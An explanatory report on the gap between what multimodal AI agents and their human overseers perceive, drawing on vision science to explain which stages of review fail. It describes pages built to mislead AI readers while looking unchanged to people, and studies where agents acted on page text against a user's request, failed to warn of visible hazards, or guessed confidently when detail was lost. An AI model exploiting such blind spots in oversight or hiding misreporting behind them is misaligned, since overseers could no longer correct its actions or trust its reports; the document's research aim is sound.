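# Machine Perception and Human Overseer Perception in Multimodal Oversight: Thresholds, Metrics and What Reviewers Catch

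## What is the perception gap between an AI agent and its human overseer?

A multimodal agent is an AI system that takes in images, sound or video as well as text and then carries out actions, such as clicking through a website, filling a shopping cart or steering a robot around a house. Its overseer, or reviewer, is the person who watches it, approves its actions in advance or checks its records afterwards. The perception gap is the difference between what in an input can affect the model and what the overseer perceives. The two often take in different things from the same web page or recording, because some content reaches the model without the person noticing it, and some that the person easily notices never reaches the model. The overseer may therefore approve an action while misunderstanding what the agent was responding to.

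### Agents, overseers and threat models

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) lists the inputs these systems combine: image regions, text, audio, video, the state of a program's interface and results from other software tools. An agent that operates a computer usually works in a loop. In OpenAI's *Computer use* guide, a developer's program sends the model a task, and the model returns actions such as clicks. The program performs them and sends back a screenshot of the updated screen, and the cycle repeats until the model requests no more actions.

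Screenshots are one of several ways an agent can perceive what is on a screen. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* gives Claude models screenshots and control of the mouse and keyboard, but for work that stays inside web pages, Anthropic recommends a separate tool that reads the page itself. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) adds accessibility trees, the structured outlines of buttons and labels that screen readers for blind users rely on. Two agents on the same product page may therefore receive quite different input.

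Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, reserve the term "human oversight" for people who reduce the risks of an AI system, usually while it is running. The overseer and the user can be different people, such as when a patient talks to a mental-health chatbot while somebody else monitors the conversation. The paper adopts four requirements from earlier research. The overseer must know enough about the system and the effects of intervening, have the power to change what happens, be in control of their own actions, which fatigue can undermine, and want to do the job properly. The perception gap mainly affects the first requirement. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, from December 2027 for some categories and August 2028 for others.

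In a consumer product, the user and the overseer are generally the same person. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how this works in Google's browser. The agent lists each step in a work log as it goes, and the user can pause it or take over at any time. Before a purchase, the agent should stop for permission or hand the last step to the user. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* also has the user review a plan at the start. Google tells users there that monitoring is "the most important way to protect against risk", and holds them responsible for what the agent does, including unexpected purchases. Oversight therefore depends heavily on what the user notices. Someone watching live sees the web page, while someone who approves a single step or reads the log later may see only a short description of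 it.

Security specialists set out such dependencies in a threat model, a statement of what an adversary can do, what counts as harm and what the defence assumes. Ditz and colleagues build theirs in four steps: mapping how data moves through the system and what needs protection, listing the threats, choosing countermeasures, and checking for omissions. Threat models for multimodal agents often include an assumption about human sight. A perturbation is a change someone makes to an input, often meant to be small. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model errs although a person would judge it unchanged or harmless, such as a photograph of a cat that a program labels as a dog after slight shifts in brightness. Ditz and colleagues say such attacks embed "imperceptible patterns" in inputs. Although the attacks target a machine, "imperceptible" is a claim about people, which an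 experiment could in principle check.

### One screenshot, two paths

A screenshot of a product page from a large monitor might be 3,840 pixels wide and 2,160 high, with some small print in letters 12 pixels tall.

The system usually shrinks the file before the model receives it. Under the rule in Anthropic's *Vision* guide, recent Claude models receive an ordinary image of this size at 2,576 × 1,449 pixels, and other Claude models receive it at 1,456 × 819. The small print is then about 8 pixels tall at the larger size and under 5 at the smaller, and Anthropic warns that resizing can make text less legible. The system next divides the image into blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, which gives 4,784 blocks at the larger size and 1,560 at the smaller. An encoder, the part of the neural network that handles images, turns the blocks into numbers that the rest of the model can use. The system does not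 automatically shrink screenshots from agents that operate a computer. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the company's interface rejects these screenshots if they are too large, so the developer's own program has to reduce them beforehand. How much detail the model gets therefore depends partly on code that the overseer will probably never look at.

OpenAI uses blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and lets developers choose a level of detail. Its GPT-6 Astra model receives the example screenshot at full size on the "original" setting, but on "low" the picture has to fit within 512 × 512 pixels, which leaves the small print less than 2 pixels tall. Neither company's models receive the image file's metadata, which is information about the picture stored alongside it. What a machine can read from the same file therefore depends on the model, the setting and the program between the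 file and the model.

The person views the same file on a laptop or phone, which may also shrink the picture. Brightness, glare and viewing distance affect how much of it reaches the eye. The eye resolves fine detail only near the point where the person is looking, and it needs a certain contrast to make out anything at all. Vision scientists measure these limits as detection thresholds. Attention then selects among the things the eye could resolve, and this is where the two paths differ most. The encoder processes every block of the picture, whereas a person checking an order looks at only a handful of places.

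### A formal definition

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is Not What AI Gets*, put the gap into symbols. They study web pages that look ordinary to people and mislead AI systems. For a page w, they write vis(w) for the human-visible content, meaning whatever is perceptible in the page as the browser draws it. They write ext(w) for the machine-extractable content, meaning whatever an automated reader such as a web crawler or a multimodal model can take from it. The gap is what remains of the second after subtracting the first:

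Δ(w) = ext(w) ∖ vis(w)

Harmless pages also have small perception gaps that serve a purpose, so a gap is not a sign of wrongdoing. Shi and colleagues give accessibility attributes as an example. A written description of a product photo is there for screen readers, and sighted visitors do not normally see it.

To describe an attack they compare the original page w with an altered version w′ and impose a condition:

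d_H(vis(w), vis(w′)) ≤ ε

Here d_H is a human-perceptual distance, which measures how different the two pages look to a person, and ε (epsilon) is the largest difference the definition allows. The altered page must stay within that limit while carrying a signal that changes how an automated reader interprets it. Shi and colleagues point out that this differs from the requirement in most work on adversarial examples. They require the visible interface itself to stay the same, whereas most of that work requires only that a person put the altered image in the same class as before, so a picture of a cat can have visible speckle as long as a person still sees a cat.

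Shi and colleagues do not set a value for ε analytically, and they assume the condition holds by construction. This is enough for the test pages whose visible part has not changed, because the distance is zero and any ε will do. Their other test pages contain changed pixels, and for these they rely on the changes being "visually negligible". That may well be right, but it is a claim about human observers, and one cannot use the formula to confirm it without choosing a distance measure and a value for ε.

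The definition also differs from oversight in practice in two ways. Its distance compares the altered page with the original, but an overseer ordinarily has only one page and nothing to compare it with. And vis(w) contains what is perceptible, which is more than any particular reviewer will perceive at a given time.

### People also see what models miss

Shi and colleagues add that vis(w) is in general a subset of ext(w), meaning that a machine can extract everything a person can see. This assumption is sufficient for attacks that exploit the machine's extra access. It is reasonable for all possible automated readers of a page taken together, but it often fails for a particular agent at work.

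An overseer sometimes sees content that the agent never receives. In Parker's account of Chrome's design, the user sees the whole page, including advertisements, but the browser withholds embedded frames from the agent if they come from sites unrelated to the task. An agent can also miss content because of timing. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes computer-use agents as blind between screenshots and cites an average of 6.51 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. A person watching live would see a notice appear and vanish in that time.

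In other cases the model receives the image but misinterprets it. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions. The best, GPT-6 Astra, answered 65.6% correctly in at least one of three attempts, and only 27.5% of the counting questions. These figures exaggerate the everyday difference between people and models, because the researchers kept only questions that three people had all answered correctly and then removed those that models found easy. *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests the ability to see whole figures in scattered cues, did not require that people succeed on every item, and the human average was 66%. On a matched set of 60 items, two people scored 67% and three models scored between 18% and 30%. But people were not better at everything, since the best model beat the human average on one family of tasks, 88% to 71%.

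A model can also recognise something and not mention it. *Beyond the Task* (Rahman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on household errands in simulated homes where a hazard slowly grew, such as a puddle spreading toward a power strip. The hazard was in the camera's view during 51% to 81% of the errands, depending on the agent. In 60 such runs, the owner received one warning. When the same models saw the images in order, with no errand to run, all four said every time that the danger was growing. An overseer who sees the puddle and assumes the agent has taken it into account makes a similar mistake to one who misses small print.

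### Five stages at which a reviewer can fail

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for a white T-shirt in medium. The product page includes the advice "Runs small, order one size up", so the agent puts a large in the cart. The user has already tried the shirt on in a shop and knows that medium fits. Text on the page has changed what the agent does, although nobody has attacked it, and the user can miss the change at any of five stages.

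1. The content is not displayed. The advice sits further down the page than the part on the user's screen, or the user is reading only the work log, which reports that a T-shirt is in the cart.
2. It is displayed but below threshold. The user is following along in a small preview window where the letters are too tiny to make out, however hard he or she looks.
3. It is visible but not attended to. The advice is in clear type beside the size menu while the user checks the colour and the price.
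4. The user looks at it and does not recognise it as important. It passes for the usual shop advice, and it does not occur to the user that the agent might follow it.
5. The user recognises the problem and does not act on it. He or she notices the large, means to change it, and clicks "confirm" out of habit.

Vision research offers some support for separating the third and fourth stages. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026), on how people miss AI-made edits in pictures, adapts a two-step account of visual search in which a person first attends to a place and then recognizes what is there. A person can do the first and fail at the second, an error researchers call "looked but failed to see".

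The chance that the reviewer catches the problem is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅, where p₁ is the chance that the content is displayed, p₂ is the chance that it is above threshold given that it is displayed, and so on through the five stages. With 90% at every stage, an invented figure, the reviewer would catch only 59% of problems. Real stages are less separate than this, since a person who knows where to look can make out print they would miss at a glance. Even so, a safety engineer can use a measured threshold to predict misses more reliably than catches. If p₂ is close to zero, the reviewer will almost certainly miss the content, but even if p₂ is close to one, the reviewer may still miss it because of a failure at any of the other four stages.

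Researchers have thresholds from experiments with human observers and image-comparison scores such as SSIM and LPIPS, which a computer calculates from two pictures without a human observer. Both seem to belong at the second stage. How much of a threat model for human oversight can rest on them depends on which of the five stages they actually describe, and how well.

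## How are the limits of human sight measured?

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to what people report perceiving, and its methods can test whether an overseer can see something on a screen. Researchers show people a stimulus near the limit of visibility many times, at different strengths, and count how often they answer correctly. They plot the results as a curve and choose a point on it as the detection threshold.

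### A detection experiment, step by step

In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) measured how fine a pattern people can see on a screen. They mounted a 27-inch monitor on rails and moved it toward or away from each of 18 observers to make the pattern look coarser or finer. On each trial, the observer saw two brief displays and had to say which one contained a striped patch, so guessing would be right half the time. The QUEST program used the answers to choose the next level to test. After 30 to 50 trials, the researchers fitted a curve to the observer's answers to estimate that person's limit.

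The curve is called a psychometric function. It relates the strength of the stimulus to the probability of a correct answer or, in some experiments, of the answer "yes". Many researchers use a formula named after the engineer Waloddi Weibull. *Spatiotemporal integration of visual stimuli*, a study for the design of artificial retinas, gives it in this form:

P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × (1 − e^(−(x/α)^β))

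Here x is the strength of the stimulus and γ is the guess rate, which is 0.5 when there are two possible answers. The lapse rate λ covers mistakes on easy trials, such as pressing the wrong key. α shifts the curve toward weaker or stronger stimuli, and β controls its steepness.

Many experiments vary stimulus strength by changing contrast. For a striped pattern, researchers usually report Michelson contrast, which is the difference between the brightest and darkest luminance divided by their sum. Luminance is the amount of light a surface sends toward the viewer, measured in candelas per square metre. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* (May and Solomon, 2013) reports that β is around 3 when people detect contrast. A hypothetical observer with that steepness, α at 1% contrast and no lapses would perform as follows.

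| Contrast | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 51% |
| 0.5% | 56% |
| 0.75% | 67% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 1.25% | 93% |
| 1.5% | 98% |

In this table, accuracy rises gradually with contrast, so the threshold depends on the accuracy a researcher chooses to define it. It is 0.89% contrast for 75% correct and 1.17% for 90% correct. *Spatiotemporal integration of visual stimuli* uses 75% for its two-choice task. *Action Planning and the Timescale of Evidence Accumulation* uses the 82% point, where x equals α. At half of α, the invented observer does slightly better than chance, so a pattern "below threshold" still has some effect on the answers.

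Older theory included a kind of fixed threshold, assuming that a blank display never triggers the detection mechanism and that every error is therefore an unlucky guess. May and Solomon note that several predictions from this assumption turned out to be false. *Is There a Threshold?*, a Hanover College teaching page, gives the modern position that there is no single intensity at which detection begins.

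Experimenters also try to keep inattention out of their thresholds. Ashraf and colleagues excluded 13 of 162 data points from the rail experiment as outliers, which they thought were most likely due to lapses of attention. This is sensible when measuring eyesight, but the resulting threshold leaves out one kind of error that matters in supervision.

### Yes/no answers, forced choice and d-prime

The rail experiment used a two-alternative forced-choice task, in which the observer knows that one of two displays contains the pattern. In a yes/no task, the observer sees one display and reports whether the pattern is there. An overseer's job is closer to yes/no, because overseers aren't shown two web pages and told that one has been altered.

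Yes/no answers depend on how willing a person is to say yes. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to see. According to the theory, every display produces an internal impression of some strength, which varies randomly from trial to trial even when the display is blank. The observer says yes when the impression exceeds a personal cut-off, called the criterion. Saying yes when the pattern is present is a hit, and saying yes when it is absent is a false alarm. The ability to tell the two cases apart, d-prime, is the distance between the average impressions, in units of their random spread:

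d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Suppose an observer says yes on 80% of the trials with a pattern and on 20% of those without. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d-prime is about 1.68. In forced choice, the same observer compares two impressions, each with its own random variation, so their difference varies √2 times as much as either one. The expected proportion correct is therefore the area under the bell curve below 1.68/√2, or 1.19, which is about 88%, compared with 80% in the yes/no task.

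A stricter criterion can change the hit rate much more than this. If that observer allowed a false-alarm rate of only 2.5%, the hit rate would fall from 80% to 39% with no change in d-prime. A reviewer who sees hundreds of harmless pages for every bad one has good reason to use a strict criterion.

Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, simulated an observer whose d-prime reached 1 at 10% contrast, using three criteria for saying yes, with false-alarm rates of 2.5%, 10% and 40%. From their equations, this observer would say yes half the time at about 14% contrast with the strictest criterion, 11% with the middle one and 5% with the most lenient. A study that reported only the 50% point would find almost a threefold difference in "threshold" between people with identical vision but different criteria. Lesmes and colleagues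 therefore define the threshold as the stimulus strength at which d-prime is 1, which equals about 76% correct in forced choice.

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make the same complaint about research on people who watch for rare events. If hits decline over time, the watchers may be seeing less well or may have become more reluctant to respond. False alarms help distinguish these explanations, because they rise when sensitivity falls and drop when the criterion becomes stricter. If false alarms were already very rare at the start, researchers cannot tell which explanation is right. Forced choice avoids most of this problem, though observers can still favour one of the two displays.

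### Just-noticeable differences and Weber's law

Many questions about altered images concern a difference between two visible things. *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* defines the just-noticeable difference as the smallest physical difference that allows a chosen level of performance. Its value therefore depends on the level chosen, as a detection threshold does.

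Under Weber's law, which dates from the nineteenth century, the just-noticeable difference grows in proportion to the starting level. If a person can just tell 100 candelas per square metre from 101, they will need about 202 to notice a change from 200. The law works reasonably well in bright light, but in dim light people need a larger percentage change. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, describe the standard account, in which contrast sensitivity in dim conditions rises with the square root of the light reaching the retina and then levels off. A reviewer with a dimmed phone may therefore miss faint patterns that are visible at full brightness.

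### Size on the retina

The eye responds to the size of the image on the retina, which depends on the object's size and distance. Vision scientists combine the two into visual angle. For an object of size s at distance d, the angle is 2 × arctan(s/(2d)). An object one centimetre wide, seen from 57 centimetres away, covers about one degree, or 60 minutes of arc.

The useful unit for screens is pixels per degree. A 27-inch monitor with 3,840 × 2,160 pixels, viewed from 60 centimetres, has about 67. Display makers have long treated 60 as the limit of the eye because it corresponds to 20/20 vision. Ashraf and colleagues used their moving monitor to find a higher mean limit of 94 pixels per degree for black-and-white patterns, and some individuals reached 120. The limits were 89 for red-green patterns and 53 for yellow-violet ones. Most of the observers were students or members of the researchers'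 laboratory, with a mean age of 25.5, so 94 is probably too high for the general population.

These limits apply where the person is looking. The limit was 2.3 times lower for black-and-white patterns 10 degrees away from that point, and almost 5 times lower for coloured patterns. At 20 degrees, the median observer could resolve 22 pixels per degree. The monitor in the example is about 53 degrees wide, so someone reading the price in the middle of a page cannot make out small print near the edge without moving their eyes.

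The small print from the shopping page is 12 pixels tall and covers about 11 minutes of arc at full size on this monitor. Most people could read it, since a letter on the 20/20 line of an eye chart covers 5 minutes. If the page appears in a preview window 10 centimetres wide, the letters shrink to under 2 minutes. Even a person who resolves 120 pixels per degree, twice the 20/20 standard, would need letters of about 2.5 minutes.

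### The contrast sensitivity function

Acuity describes the finest pattern that people can see at high contrast, but most of what they look at is coarser and fainter. The contrast sensitivity function (CSF) describes how sensitive people are to contrast at each level of fineness. To measure it, a researcher finds the lowest contrast at which a person can see stripes of a certain fineness, called the contrast threshold, and repeats this for other finenesses. Sensitivity is one divided by the threshold. Fineness is measured in cycles per degree, where a cycle is one light stripe plus one dark stripe. Since a cycle needs at least two pixels, 94 pixels per degree corresponds to 47 cycles per degree.

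Human contrast sensitivity is highest at a few cycles per degree. Cai and colleagues put the peak between 2 and 4, depending on luminance and other conditions. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), which reports such tests on AI models, puts the human peak at 4 to 6. Sensitivity falls for finer patterns because the eye's optics blur them. It also falls for very broad patterns because neighbouring cells in the visual system inhibit one another, which makes gradual changes in illumination less noticeable. According to *The Contrast Sensitivity Function* (Hou, Lu and colleagues, 2021), the CSF correlates better with everyday vision than acuity does.

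### Can a person see one step of grey?

Digital images usually store brightness in 256 levels, from 0 to 255, and a change of just one level may be visible. On a standard sRGB display, the luminance for level v, as a share of white, is ((v/255 + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4, except at the very darkest levels. Level 128 gives 0.2159 and level 129 gives 0.2195, an increase of about 1.7%. Alternating stripes of these two greys have a Michelson contrast of about 0.8%.

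People can see contrasts as low as one step of grey in an 8-bit image. May and Solomon compiled detection thresholds from several laboratories, defining the threshold as the contrast at which observers were correct 82% of the time. To detect stripes on a blank background, three observers in one study needed contrasts of 0.6%, 0.8% and 2.2%, and the threshold in another study was about 0.9%. The two observers in a third study were more sensitive, as stripes with contrasts between 0.23% and 0.4% were above their detection thresholds. One step of grey has at least twice the contrast these two needed. Cai and colleagues avoided 8-bit images in their own tests because the rounding errors are often larger than human detection thresholds.

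This example assumes ideal conditions: a plain grey background, stripes of the right width, and an observer who is looking for them. A single pixel one level brighter than its neighbours is too small for anyone to see. The example also does not carry over to other grey levels. Going from 20 to 21 raises the luminance by 7%, while going from 250 to 251 raises it by 0.9%. Light reflecting off the screen makes the darker step much less visible. A reflection equal to 5% of the display's white reduces that step from 7% to 0.9%. A limit expressed in pixel levels therefore allows different amounts of visible change in different parts of a picture and in different rooms.

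### How other content hides a pattern

Visual masking is the rise in a signal's detection threshold caused by other content near it. In measurements compiled by May and Solomon, Tim Meese and colleagues asked people to detect an increase in the contrast of existing stripes. With no stripes to begin with, the threshold was about 0.9%. People needed an extra 2.3% when the existing stripes had 10% contrast, and an extra 5.4% when they had 32%. One step of grey, at 0.8%, would be hard to detect against either set of existing stripes.

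Very faint background stripes can instead make a small change easier to detect. When the existing contrast was 1%, an extra 0.34% was enough to be detected.

*Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) points out that distortions in natural images rarely appear on a uniform background and that textures usually mask them. Web pages often have both textured and uniform areas, such as a photograph of a knitted jumper beside a plain white margin. The same perturbation could be invisible in the jumper and visible in the margin, so one threshold for the whole screenshot would be wrong for at least part of it.

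### Predicting thresholds with castleCSF

No laboratory can test every combination of fineness, brightness, colour, size, position and flicker. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combines measurements from 18 studies into one model that predicts thresholds across all of these. The model splits a pattern into black-white, red-green and yellow-violet components. It multiplies the contrast of each by the eye's estimated sensitivity under the specified conditions, squares the three results and adds them up, and the pattern is at the threshold when the total is 1.

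The paper describes how sensitivity varies:

- Larger patterns are easier to detect, up to a size that depends on their fineness.
- Sensitivity to static black-and-white patterns starts to fall again on extremely bright displays, above about 1,000 candelas per square metre.
- Fine patterns lose visibility faster than coarse ones as they move away from the point of gaze.
- Older people are less sensitive, mainly because less light gets through the eye and the pupil opens less in the dark.
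- Glare from a surrounding area of different brightness reduces sensitivity, as do focusing errors when the screen is very close.

The evidence on distance is mixed, since the later experiment with the moving monitor found no consistent effect beyond the change in visual angle.

castleCSF's average error is 3.59 decibels, or a factor of about 1.5. If the model predicts a threshold of 1%, the measured value would typically lie between 0.7% and 1.5%. People differ from one another by about as much, so a model of the average observer can hardly do better. But the researchers calculated this error after giving each study its own correction factor, because overall sensitivity varied with the procedure and equipment. Someone applying the model to a new situation would have no such correction.

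A safety engineer could use castleCSF to estimate whether a faint pattern on a plain background is visible from a given distance on a given screen. The engineer would have to know or assume the distance, the brightness and the size of the pattern. For a photograph, the engineer would need to combine castleCSF with a model of masking.

### Reading text, and what the WCAG ratios mean

People need more detail to read a word than to detect that something is printed there. An overseer may recognise a grey line at the bottom of a page as text without being able to make out a letter. Ashraf and colleagues included text in their study of screen resolution, and the limits closely matched those for stripes. However, the task was to pick the sharper of two images, so the study measured when people notice blur in text, which happens well before they become unable to read it.

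Designers often judge legibility by the contrast ratio defined in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The ratio is (L₁ + 0.05)/(L₂ + 0.05), where L₁ and L₂ are the luminances of the lighter and darker colours as fractions of white's luminance, and 0.05 allows for reflected light. Black on white has the highest ratio, 21:1. The widely used AA level requires at least 4.5:1 for ordinary text and 3:1 for large text, while the stricter AAA level requires at least 7:1 for ordinary text.

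W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* derives these numbers from the minimum of 3:1 that two older standards for display screens recommended for people with normal vision. People with 20/40 vision, which W3C calls typical at about age 80, have lost contrast sensitivity by a factor of roughly 1.5, so W3C multiplies 3 by 1.5 to get 4.5. Similar reasoning for 20/80 vision gives 7. The factor of 1.5 comes from research on patients at an eye practice, which W3C's *Appendix E References* lists as a single page in a 2004 journal supplement.

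The multiplication is inexact because a contrast ratio is not proportional to contrast. A ratio of 3:1 is a Michelson contrast of 50%. Raising that contrast by a factor of 1.5 gives 75%, which is a ratio of 7:1. The guidelines are better treated as reasonable conventions for comfortable reading than as measured limits.

W3C's minimum contrast ratios are not detection thresholds, so a threat model should not treat text as hidden just because it fails them. Light grey text at level 238 on a white page fails badly, with a ratio of only 1.16:1, but its Michelson contrast is about 7%, several times what people need to detect stripes. In large letters it would be faint but still visible to many people. Meeting the minimum also does not guarantee that a person can read the text. The ratio does not account for viewing distance, and W3C notes that the smoothing of letter edges can make thin type much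 fainter on screen than its specified colour.

### Testing whether two images look the same

Engineers call image compression "visually lossless" if it changes the file but people cannot see the difference. The international standard ISO/IEC 29170-2 includes a demanding test for this. The observer sees two pictures side by side, one of which is the unchanged original, while the other alternates between the original and the compressed version several times a second. Any visible difference appears as flicker, and the observer has to choose the picture that flickers. The usual limit for visually lossless is 75% correct, halfway between guessing (50%) and a perfect score, so a compressed image can pass even if observers do somewhat better than chance.

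Flicker makes visible small changes that people would miss when comparing two still pictures. If observers cannot find a perturbation by flicker, an overseer on a similar screen at a similar distance will almost certainly miss it too, unless they zoom in. An overseer may also miss a perturbation that observers do find, because the overseer has no original for comparison.

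## What can multimodal models detect in an image?

Screen brightness, room lighting and viewing distance affect what a human overseer sees in an image, but they don't change the pixel values a multimodal model receives. The model also has no point of gaze, so small print gets the same number of pixels in the corner of a page as in the middle. What the model can detect depends on how many pixels it receives, how the network encodes them, and whether the part that writes the answer uses the encoding.

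### From pixels to an answer

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a small adapter converts the encoder's numbers into a form the language model can process, and the language model combines them with the text and writes the answer. Detail can disappear at any step. Resizing removes some of it before the encoder starts, and the encoder may produce almost the same numbers for two different pictures.

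Some recent models, such as Google's Gemma 4 12B, have no separate visual encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compared models with and without one by measuring how well they predict the text that accompanies an image, before and after shuffling the image's blocks. After shuffling, the two designs did about equally well on most types of image, so the encoder's advantage came from information about layout, above all the ability to read text in images.

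Information that gets through the encoder may still not affect the answer. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined the internal layers of three models on twelve sets of visual questions. They could read the evidence for the correct answer from the middle layers of the language part, but it had little influence on the output until the last layers. When they gradually blurred the images, a substantial fraction of the answers never changed and still counted as correct. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the detail in question.

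The language part can also make up for a weak encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the visual features in three models and found that the language part largely recovered the lost performance. Testing the encoder alone can therefore underestimate or overestimate what the whole model can do.

### An eye exam for current models

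Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, gave seven models the equivalent of an optician's letter chart. Each image showed a random five-character code in black on a small white label, surrounded by plain grey. A red ring marked the label so that the models did not have to search for it. The researchers printed the codes in ten sizes on four sizes of background, and estimated the letter height at which a model read half the codes exactly. These are the results at the companies' default settings, in pixels of the original image:

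| Model | Image 1,024 pixels wide | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

On the smaller images, the models did about as well as a person at a desk, for whom a 20/20 letter is 5.6 pixels tall on the 27-inch monitor from the earlier examples. Newer Claude models receive the small print on the shopping page at 8 pixels, which should be easy for them to read, but the older limit shrinks it to roughly the size at which the models failed on half the codes.

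Most of the decline on large images comes from resizing. On the largest background, Claude's newer limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the older one, and the smallest readable text differed by almost the same factor (1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet). Resizing does not explain all of the decline, because Qwen received the three smaller backgrounds at full size and still needed larger letters as the background grew.

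An agent can get around some of this by zooming in. Vohra and Xu also asked 601 questions about small objects in large photographs. Cutting each photograph into as many as nine overlapping tiles raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11 to 14.5 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose more, from 50.7% to 83.7%, because OpenAI's service had rejected many of the uncut photographs as too large. So the smallest detail an agent can make out depends on whether its software zooms in.

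When a detail was lost, Claude and Gemini each said about half the time that they could not tell. But Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of these cases, compared with 5% to 9% for Claude. An overseer who can see the detail has no reason to suspect that the agent is guessing.

These models are recent but come from their makers' small and middle ranges. The codes were also black on white, so the exam measures acuity, not how faint a pattern a model can detect.

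### Asking a model whether it sees a pattern

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tried to measure how faint a pattern models can detect by treating them as observers in a vision experiment. They made square images of random noise, each filtered to contain detail at only one scale, from very broad blotches up to 32 cycles per degree. Images have no visual angle for a model, so they assumed a display with 64 pixels per degree, which made each 256-pixel image 4 degrees wide. They used 160 contrast levels from 0 to 80%.

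The researchers asked a yes/no question about each image, such as "Is there a pattern on the image?", using 25 different wordings. Ten varied the noun ("structure", "motif", "design"), ten added a word such as "visible" or "discernible", and five changed the word order. They showed each model ten different noise images for every combination of contrast, fineness and wording. They then fitted a Weibull curve to the share of yes answers, took the contrast at which the curve reached 50% as the threshold, and averaged the resulting sensitivities over the 25 wordings.

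One study compared the contrast sensitivity of eight open models with a standard human contrast sensitivity function, using a correlation and an error. The correlation shows whether a model's curve has the same shape as the human curve. The error measures how far apart the two curves are in units of sensitivity, where a sensitivity of 100 corresponds to a threshold of 1% contrast.

| Model | Correlation with human curve | Error |
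|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.86 | 131.6 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.84 | 131.6 |
| Magma 8B | 0.76 | 131.2 |
| InternVL2.5 4B | 0.69 | 125.2 |
| InternVL3 2B | 0.59 | 125.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.54 | 109.8 |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.37 | 126.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.31 | 130.6 |

No model matched the human curve in both shape and scale, and the two with the most human-like shape had the largest errors. Correlation measures similarity in shape but not height, so a curve with a tenth of human sensitivity at every fineness would still correlate perfectly with the human curve. Most models were much less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, and some appeared more sensitive to fine ones. Model size did not predict how human-like the curve was, as the 3B version of Qwen had a far more human-like curve than the 7B version.

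The curves do predict some of the models' behaviour. In tests of two InternVL3 models, the researchers added noise of one fineness at a time to ordinary photographs, keeping the amount constant in pixel values. Classification accuracy fell most when the noise was of the fineness to which the model had seemed most sensitive. Removing detail of that fineness also reduced accuracy more than removing other detail, though less than adding noise did.

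### How far to trust the yes answers

As with human observers, a 50% point based on yes/no answers depends partly on the criterion for saying yes. The curve that Hernández-Cámara and colleagues fitted is especially vulnerable to this problem because it has no term for false alarms and so must pass through zero at zero contrast. A model that said yes to most blank images would therefore get a very low threshold and appear highly sensitive. This could explain some of the apparent extra sensitivity to fine patterns. The study included zero-contrast images, so its data should contain the false alarms needed for a correction.

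The wording of the question also affected the results, most of all for the InternVL2.5 models. Part of this effect comes from what the words mean. One version asked "Is there a noise on the image?" and another asked about "a design". For a picture made of filtered noise, an observer with perfect sight could reasonably answer yes to the first and no to the second. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) also treats dependence on the prompt as a difference between these systems and earlier vision models. A threshold therefore applies to a model together with a question, and an agent at work is seldom asked about faint patterns.

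The contrast levels were also rather coarse, at about half a percentage point apart, while some people can detect stripes below 0.4% contrast. The study could show that a model is much worse than people, but it could not measure the sensitivity of a model that matched the best of them.

Researchers have better methods than measuring accuracy alone. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) asked models whether two photographs showed the same individual animal and calculated d-prime and the criterion from hits and false alarms. In one case, a model answered yes more often when the animals were different than when they were the same, which an accuracy score might not have revealed.

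Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, used forced-choice tasks, such as asking the model which of two patches had the higher contrast. In these tasks, a preference for one answer shifts the whole fitted curve sideways, while poor discrimination makes it shallower, so the two are easy to tell apart. When Qwen 2.5 7B compared the sizes of two circles, the curve implied that it would choose "below" only 12.5% of the time if the circles were equal, a large bias that had little to do with sight.

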